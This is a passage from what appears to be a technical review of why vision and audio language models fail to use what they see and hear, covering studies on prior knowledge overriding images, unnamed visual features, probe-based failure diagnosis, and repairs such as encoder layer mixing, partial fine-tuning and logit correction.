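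The evidence from the heads is too weak to settle the matter. Sudheer and colleagues tested 100 clips and counted a head if disabling it changed the error rate by at least 0.01, or one clip. They also didn't probe for whether sound and picture matched. Models often reach a stable answer late even when they are correct, so a late stable answer doesn't by itself indicate a preference.

The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. They suggest weakening the hidden states in layers 20 to 24 to see whether the model then relies more on sound and picture, but they haven't run that experiment. If accuracy stayed at chance, that would count against their explanation.

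### Prior knowledge that contradicts the image

In vision models, the most commonly suspected cause is what the language model already knows. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested whether unusual details survive inside the model. Using only real photographs, they trained a small transformer and an image generator to redraw a picture from the image tokens at the last layer of three frozen models. They then gave the system altered pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs.

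People who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures found the altered number 93.4% to 97.8% of the time, but the three models almost never gave that number when asked. Nothing in the generator's training on normal animals would lead it to add an extra leg, so the altered leg count must have been in the image tokens.

Seeing a leg in the redrawn picture doesn't show that the rest of the model could use that information. The redrawing system is far more powerful than a linear probe or the output matrix, and the models may have kept the shapes of five legs without computing how many there were.

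For the second test, Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 examples in which the image contradicts common knowledge about colour, size, count, weight, or place and time. The model answers each question twice, once when told to consider only the image and once when told to ignore it. An example counts as correct only if the model ranks the right answer highest both times.

Six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters averaged 14.7%. Choosing at random between the two answers would score 25%, and ignoring the instruction would score 0%. The low average therefore mainly shows that the instruction has little effect, not that models always favor prior knowledge.

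Whether prior knowledge outweighed the image depended on the attribute. The models leaned towards prior knowledge for count, weight, and place and time, but towards the image for colour and size. For example, a model shown a watermelon with a red shell answered "red" when asked for the shell's usual colour, which is green.

Other studies also find that models favor the image over prior knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models answered questions about common knowledge with 86% to 96% accuracy when the image agreed with it. When the image contradicted it, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models reported what the image showed. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) used readings from intermediate layers to track such answers in three models. The models favored the usual answer at first and switched to the answer from the image in the late layers, which is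 the opposite order from a prior taking over at the end.

The error rates of newer and larger models also vary by subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer to 84.5% of counting questions about altered images, compared with 14.5% of questions in the industry category. Prior knowledge seems to override the image most reliably in counting, but counting is also where the model still has the most to compute from the image, and even a modest prior would override a weak count.

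*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests this most directly, by stopping Qwen3-VL's answer from attending to the image tokens that suggest the usual answer. For a swan with one leg, the model put nearly all its probability on "2". Blocking those tokens moved much of the probability to "1". The model had the correct count in a usable form, but cues from the rest of the swan outweighed it. The study rightly compares this with blocking the same number of unrelated tokens, though one swan can't show how often the explanation holds.

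Li and colleagues also looked for the layers that determine whether a model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. The original models followed both instructions too rarely for activation patching, so the researchers patched versions they had fine-tuned on the place-and-time examples. In all six, the choice depended on a limited band of middle-to-upper layers. Fine-tuning may have created or strengthened this mechanism, so the result is weaker evidence of why the original models failed.

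A steering vector learned from the fine-tuned models did work in the original models. Setting it towards the image or towards prior knowledge, with no written instruction, raised the average score from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random vector gave 5.9%. So for at least some examples, the model had both answers available but no reliable way to choose between them. When instructed to use only the evidence, the models followed a written sentence 73.9% of the time and an image of the same fact 45.7% of the time, although the sentence was easier to use because it stated the answer outright.

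### Visual features without matching words

The remaining explanations concern the form of the information. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, proposes that visual and language representations inside the model don't align. Suppose $v_i$ is the model's representation of thing $i$ from an image and $t_i$ its representation from text. If the two aligned in a simple way, a single matrix $M$ would satisfy

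$$M v_i \approx t_i$$

for everything the model can represent. The language model could then apply what it learned from text to images.

A matrix that aligned the two would refute the proposal, but the paper reports experiments showing that no linear transform does. It also reports that reasoning in words and adding examples to the prompt don't remove the failures. The paper argues that larger models are unlikely to align better, because images and text contain different information.

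This makes misalignment a plausible cause but doesn't prove it. The layers of a language model aren't linear, so they could connect representations that no single matrix can align. A model can also answer a question about one attribute without aligning everything else, as the perfect blinker scores of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL show. To confirm that misalignment causes a particular failure, researchers would have to improve the alignment for that attribute and check whether the answers improve.

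In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a narrower explanation and test it more directly. They argue that training on images and text rewards models for turning whatever they see into words, so models struggle to compare things that have no name. This could explain why Fu and colleagues found that encoders could match points between images when the full models couldn't.

Their test uses the same four-way point matching but separates points with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points without them, such as the spot where two frame tubes meet. They also ran the test on common shapes and random squiggles. They compared the model's best answers, with or without written reasoning, to a similarity readout from the image tokens. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in per cent.

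| Task | Model's best answers | Readout from image tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Points without names | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 86.1 | 29.0 |

The gap was larger for things without names in almost every model. InternVL3.5-2B was an exception on the photographs, but it did little better than guessing even on points with names. The readout also does somewhat worse on things without names, so names don't explain the whole difference in the answers.

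Reasoning in words lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on squiggles by 19.4 points but hardly changed its score on common shapes. Its reasoning included invented descriptions that didn't help it tell the squiggles apart. In Gemma 3 12B, the logit lens decoded a star's image token first as unrelated words, then as "triangle" and "pointed", and then as "star" at about layer 34. Tokens for unfamiliar shapes didn't settle on distinct words.

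Shahgir and colleagues taught the model made-up names for new shapes, and its accuracy at matching them improved substantially. The lens readings for the shapes also became more distinct. This suggests that names help the model match shapes, but the training also gave it extra practice with the shapes. Repeating the training with names that changed at random would show how much the names themselves contributed.

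Training directly on the matching task worked even better than teaching the model names for the shapes, though it left the shapes less distinct in the lens. A model can therefore learn to compare visual features without putting them into words. This counts against any version of the misalignment account in which the language model cannot use such features. It also supports the idea that ordinary training gives the model little reason to learn the comparison.

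The shortcut account doesn't explain InternVL3.5's failure with the blinker or the underuse of prosody, because these attributes already have ordinary names, such as "left", "angry" and "question". Nobody has yet reported whether the score for "left" rises at all when the left blinker is on. That measurement would show whether something outweighs the attribute or the output layers can't use it.

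## Predicting and repairing failures from the stage where they occur

We can test a diagnosis by comparing a repair at the suspected stage with a repair elsewhere. If InternVL3.5's final hidden state encodes the blinker's side and the model only fails to choose the right word, correcting that choice should help more than spending the same effort on the encoder. Better accuracy after a single repair is much weaker evidence, because training almost any part of a network on the right examples can raise accuracy, and help from outside the model may contain the answer.

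A diagnosis can also be useful before the model answers, if probes can predict which kind of failure will occur and therefore which repair to apply.

### Sorting failures with a tree of questions

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried this on questions that require both recognising a subject and knowing a fact about it, such as which country a building is in. They combined questions from PopVQA with questions about plants and animals, then dropped any that at least one of their four models could answer from a blank picture, leaving 6,979 questions. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

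Four yes-or-no decisions sort each model's results, and each result passes through two or three of them:

1. Does the model recognise the subject? It has to say yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same kind.
2. If it doesn't, is a degraded image to blame? The researchers created these cases by blurring, adding noise to, compressing and shrinking pictures that the model had recognised, until it stopped saying yes to the right name.
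3. If it does recognise the subject, does it answer the question correctly?
4. If it answers incorrectly, does it succeed when the question names the subject?

These decisions lead to five outcomes. An unrecognised subject counts as a "visual-evidence failure" if the picture was degraded and an "unknown entity" otherwise. A correct answer is a success. A wrong answer counts as an "unrecallable fact" if naming the subject corrects it and an "unknown fact" otherwise. With degraded pictures excluded, unknown facts accounted for 37% to 38% of PopVQA questions and 51% to 64% of the nature questions. Unrecallable facts accounted for 13% to 21% across both.

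Failures labeled "unrecallable" resemble the late-arrival problem, but some probably get the label by chance, because rewording a failed question will fix some answers whatever the cause. Venhoff and colleagues found Gemma 3 12B equally accurate with a picture and with a name, so for that model at least, many corrections may be offset by answers that go wrong once the name is added. Vo and colleagues don't count these new errors.

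### Predicting the outcome before the answer begins

The researchers trained one probe for each decision on hidden states from four later layers of each model, saved before the model started generating its answer. The probes for the first two decisions worked best on the last image token, and those for the other two worked best on the last eight tokens of the prompt. Multiplying the probes' probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that branch's outcome. If a question has a 0.8 chance of recognition, then a 0.7 chance of a wrong answer, then a 0.3 chance that the name would fix it, the probability of an unrecallable fact is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.17.

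They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the probe flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, so a random probe scores about the target class's share of the data. The table shows averages over the four models, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score the best probe closes.

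| Decision | Best probe | Chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject recognised | 86.7 | 74.5 | 48% |
| Image degraded | 97.0 | 31.4 | 96% |
| Answer correct | 62.7 | 29.6 | 47% |
| Fact accessible by name | 53.5 | 49.8 | 7% |

The 86.7 for recognition is weaker evidence than it seems, because most subjects were recognised. The probe could have scored 97.0 on degraded images by detecting noise or blur rather than whether the subject is still recognisable, because every picture in that class is corrupted and every picture in the class it competes with is clean. Comparing equally corrupted pictures that the model does and doesn't recognise would show which of these the probe detects. The same shortcut may help the recognition probe, since the tree also counts the corrupted pictures as recognition failures.

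Some of the chance levels are also puzzling. Vo and colleagues say they made the degraded and unknown-entity classes equal in size, which should put chance near 50 instead of 31.4. Unknown facts clearly outnumber unrecallable ones, so chance for the last decision should be far from 50 unless they balanced those classes too. The probe for the last decision may therefore be somewhat better or worse than the 7% suggests, though the researchers themselves call its signal weak.

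The probe for correct answers has stronger support. It scored 62.7, against 56.2 for a classifier that read the finished answer, so the hidden states contain information that helps predict errors before the model has written anything. But the probe transferred poorly, and its score fell to 51.9 when it was trained on PopVQA and tested on the nature questions.

A single classifier that predicted all five outcomes had an average score of 41.2, compared with 49.2 for the tree. This comparison slightly favours the tree, because the researchers chose the tree's probes using test results but chose the single classifier's settings using separate validation data.

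Kogilathota and colleagues' *HALP* (2026) also reads hidden states before the first word of the answer. As Vo and colleagues describe it, *HALP* uses the states of image and question tokens to predict the risk of hallucination. This prediction is enough to decide whether the model should refuse to answer or pass the question to a stronger model, but it doesn't indicate whether a clearer picture or a missing fact would help. The tree can produce a similar overall risk by adding up its four failure probabilities.

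### Giving each failure its own help

Vo and colleagues then use the tree's prediction to select a repair. If it predicts success, they keep the original answer. For a degraded image, GPT-5 generates a clearer version. For an unknown entity, GPT-5 names and describes the subject. For an unrecallable fact, the original model names the subject itself, and GPT-5 puts that name into the question. For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplies one to three relevant facts. After the repair, the original model answers again.

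Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL went from 4.8% to 39.6% on the nature questions, and Gemma from 31.0% to 63.9% on PopVQA.

These gains are only weak evidence that the diagnosis is accurate. In most cases the largest part came from the unknown-fact branch, where GPT-5 sees the question and can include the answer among its facts. The experiment compares accuracy before and after the targeted help, but doesn't test giving every question the same help. Supplying facts would probably also fix many unrecallable cases, so sending a question to the wrong one of these two branches may reduce accuracy only slightly. The gains were large even though the probe that chooses between the two branches performed close to chance.

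A better test would compare the tree's choices with giving GPT-5's facts to every question, and with assigning the four kinds of help at random in the same proportions. If the tree's choices beat both, the diagnosis would be contributing something. In the current test, the unrecallable branch is the most informative because GPT-5 adds no facts there. But writing the subject's name also gives the model an extra step of processing, which can help for other reasons.

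### Mixing layers of the audio encoder

Pang and colleagues designed a repair for audio models after their probes suggested that pitch, volume and similar attributes fade in the encoder's last layers. Their prompt-conditioned layer mixer gives the language model features from encoder layers 5, 15, 25 and 30 as well as the final layer. A small text model reads the question and assigns a weight $\alpha_l$ to each layer. If $H_l$ holds the features from layer $l$ and $P_l$ is that layer's own connector, the language model receives

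$$\tilde{Z} = \sum_l \alpha_l\, P_l(H_l), \qquad \sum_l \alpha_l = 1$$

The model can therefore give more weight to middle layers for a question about pitch and to later layers for a question about meaning. Training starts with the connectors and the mixer, then moves on to the language model. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

The last stage is direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model to favour a correct answer over an incorrect one more strongly than a frozen copy of itself does. This is meant to stop the model from choosing what the speaker claims over what the voice conveys. The table shows percentage accuracy on VoxParadox, which the researchers never used for training.

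| Version | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no mixer | 34.8 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned with preferences, no mixer | 40.3 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuned with mixer | 60.0 | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuned with mixer and preferences | 65.2 | 72.3 |

This is much closer to the test a diagnosis needs, because the versions without the mixer show what training achieves with only the final encoder layer. The mixer adds 25 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 23 for Qwen2-Audio. For Qwen2-Audio, the largest gains are on the attributes the probes had identified. With the mixer, accuracy rises from 36.5% to 99.5% on pitch and from 34.5% to 97.5% on volume, while accuracy on gender was already 100% without it.

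Speed is an exception in Audio Flamingo 3. It was among the attributes that seemed to fade, yet the version without the mixer scored 81.0% and the version with it scored 63.5%. Intonation doesn't fully fit the pattern either, because fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 without the mixer lowered accuracy on intonation from 34.0% to 7.5%.

The mixer also adds connectors to train, so its advantage may come partly from extra capacity. Attaching the same number of new connectors to the final encoder layer would control for that. A version with fixed weights would show whether the weights need to depend on the question. Still, the gains on pitch are better evidence than the averaged probes, since the language model receives features for each moment and can learn the order of the segments. The gains suggest that middle layers hold pitch in a form that is easier to learn from, though the final layer may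 still contain it in another form.

Preference training is harder to interpret. With the mixer, it adds 5.2 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 3.7 for Qwen2-Audio. Without the mixer, it adds 5.5 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and subtracts 1.2 for Qwen2-Audio. The language model had already learned from correct answers in the previous stage, so a small gain doesn't mean the models had few use failures. The preference pairs also drew their incorrect answers from all the wrong options, so the training didn't specifically penalise following the speaker's words.

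The whole repair reduced that habit. Audio Flamingo 3 had chosen the claimed answer in 68.5% of clips, which fell to 22.6% according to the paper or 26.3% according to Pang and colleagues' slides. The model's accuracy also rose from 37.7% to 54.8% on the voice questions of MMSU, a broader benchmark whose clips don't put the words in conflict with the voice. Its overall MMSU score fell from 51.4% to 50.6%, while Qwen2-Audio's rose from 50.8% to 55.4%. The main drawback is that the repair requires training, for which the researchers used a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

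### Training some layers and freezing the rest

Using probes, Yang, Wang and colleagues found that a speaker's age, gender and emotion were easiest to decode from layers 0 to 6 of the language model, and that meaning formed in layers 7 to 14. They therefore trained small updates to layers 0 to 14 and froze the others, so that information about the speaker could influence how the model interprets a request. They trained on 9,000 synthetic recordings, in which two voices with different attributes made the same request and the right reply depended on the speaker.

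They also trained other ranges of layers on the same data. The table shows the average reply score, where 1 means every reply suited the speaker. Both original models scored about 0 on age and emotion.

| Trained layers | Qwen2.5-Omni, age | Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | Kimi-Audio, age | Kimi-Audio, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.925 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.460 |
| 7 to 14 | 0.930 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0.310 |
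| 15 to 22 | 0.750 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 15 to 27 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 0 to 14 | 0.960 | 0.460 | 0.915 | 0.623 |
| All 28 | 0.915 | 0.393 | 0.890 | 0.623 |

The fairest comparison is between layers 7 to 14 and layers 15 to 22, since each range has eight layers. The earlier range does better in every case, and in Kimi-Audio the later range gives almost no benefit. Much of the adaptation to the speaker evidently has to happen before layer 15.

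The results don't show that the fault lies in layers 7 to 14, where the probes' accuracy started to drop. If it did, training those layers should work better than training layers 0 to 6. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training either range works about equally well, and in Kimi-Audio, training layers 0 to 6 works clearly better, although the probes found nothing wrong in those layers. Changing early layers can affect all the later ones, so training them may work well wherever the fault is. Repeating the comparison on a task unrelated to the voice would show how much of the early layers' advantage is general.

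During training, the full method adds a temporary classifier at layer 14 that pushes the hidden states to keep the speaker's attributes. The method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion score from 0.460 to 0.503 but hardly changed Kimi-Audio's. When questions about risky activities, such as repairing a lamp, were spoken in children's voices, the share of replies suited to a child rose from 7.1% to 97.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4.3% to 98.6% in Kimi-Audio.

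Training took about 70 minutes on two A100 GPUs, and scores for general helpfulness fell by about one point out of 100. Kimi-Audio seems to have learned particular voices to some extent. Its replies suited the speaker's gender 96.5% of the time with voices from the speech synthesiser used to train that attribute, but only 68.5% of the time with new voices from another synthesiser. Qwen2.5-Omni still managed 92.0% with the new voices.

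### Strengthening an earlier hidden state

*AudioLens* reported that, on clips a model gets wrong, the correct label often scores best at some middle layer and then declines. Yang and colleagues tried to counter this by taking the last token's hidden state at that peak layer $p$ and adding it again five layers later:

$$h^{(p+5)} \leftarrow h^{(p+5)} + \lambda h^{(p)}$$

The later state already contains the earlier one, because the residual stream is a running sum. Writing $u$ for everything the five layers in between have added, the result is

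$$(1+\lambda)\,h^{(p)} + u$$

Setting $\lambda = 1.25$ multiplies the earlier state's weight relative to those five layers' contribution by 2.25. The edit therefore suits cases where the earlier signal is correct but later layers outweigh it.

The researchers tested it on DeSTA2's recognition of animal sounds, using 100 clips to choose the layer and 400 to measure accuracy. The best strength gave a relative improvement of 16.3%, but this figure is slightly inflated because they chose the strength using the same 400 clips. DeSTA2 averages only 18.67% on this task across the three forms of prompt. Starting from that average, the gain would be about 3 percentage points, or 12 more clips out of 400.

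Adding states from randomly chosen layers helped less over a wide range of strengths. This is a proper control for the choice of layer, and it suggests that the chosen layer holds something useful. But it covers only one attribute, in the study's weakest case, so it doesn't show that the pattern is general. The method needs no training and only 100 labelled clips.

Other researchers have proposed the opposite edit, back-patching, for models that follow written text when speech contradicts it. According to *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), nobody has yet tested back-patching on conflicts between words and tone of voice.

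### Correcting the scores of the answers

The last place to intervene is the output. Gao and colleagues had found that audio models often prefer the right answer until they receive a false written description of the sound. Their correction, called GACL, runs the model once with the text and once without it. If the two answers differ, it moves the scores part of the way towards those from the sound alone:

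$$z = z_{joint} + \alpha\,(z_{audio} - z_{joint}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The weight $\alpha$ depends on how clearly the model prefers one answer when it has only the sound. With the default settings, a lead of 0.5 or more gives $\alpha = 0.5$, and a smaller lead gives proportionally less. Suppose the right answer trails by 2 with the text and leads by 4 without it. The corrected lead is −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1, so the answer changes. If the right answer leads by only 0.25 without the text, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and it still trails by about 1.4 after the correction.

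Always using the sound alone would fix more of these conflicts, but the model would lose the benefit of true text. Gao and colleagues therefore measured the gain on false text while limiting how far accuracy on true text could fall. Averaged over limits from 0 to 5 points, GACL gained between 25 and 41 points, depending on the model. That was 17.8 points more than the better of two earlier methods, which compare the normal scores with scores computed when the sound is missing or distorted.

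As the diagnosis predicts, the gain was large on tasks where the models usually answer correctly from the sound alone, but only 2 to 8 points for emotion, where they often don't. This agreement partly follows from how the method works, since it can only move answers towards those the model would give without the text. That limit also makes GACL a practical way to sort failures, because if the correction doesn't help, competing text is unlikely to be the main problem.

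A patching result gives better evidence about where the failure occurs. Copying the answer position's hidden state from the run without text restored most answers, while copying the states of the question's tokens restored none. The question follows the false description in these prompts, so its tokens could have carried the text's influence, but replacing their states alone apparently wasn't enough to reverse the answer.

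GACL needs no training, but it runs the model twice and requires identifying which text to remove. Task-specific fine-tuning reached 65.3% accuracy on false text over three tasks, compared with 54.0% for GACL, but fine-tuning lowered accuracy on true text by 11 points. With the same settings, GACL also worked on images with false text, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 83.5% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 55.5% to 82.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

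When no text competes with the sound, this correction has nothing to remove. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) found seven audio models near chance at judging pain from voices that spoke neutral words, although they did well when the speaker mentioned the pain. In the probed models, information about pain was easiest to read in early encoder layers and became harder with depth. Describing the acoustic cues in words improved emotion recognition on neutral sentences. This gives the language model the information as text, which works around a weak encoder or connector without repairing it.
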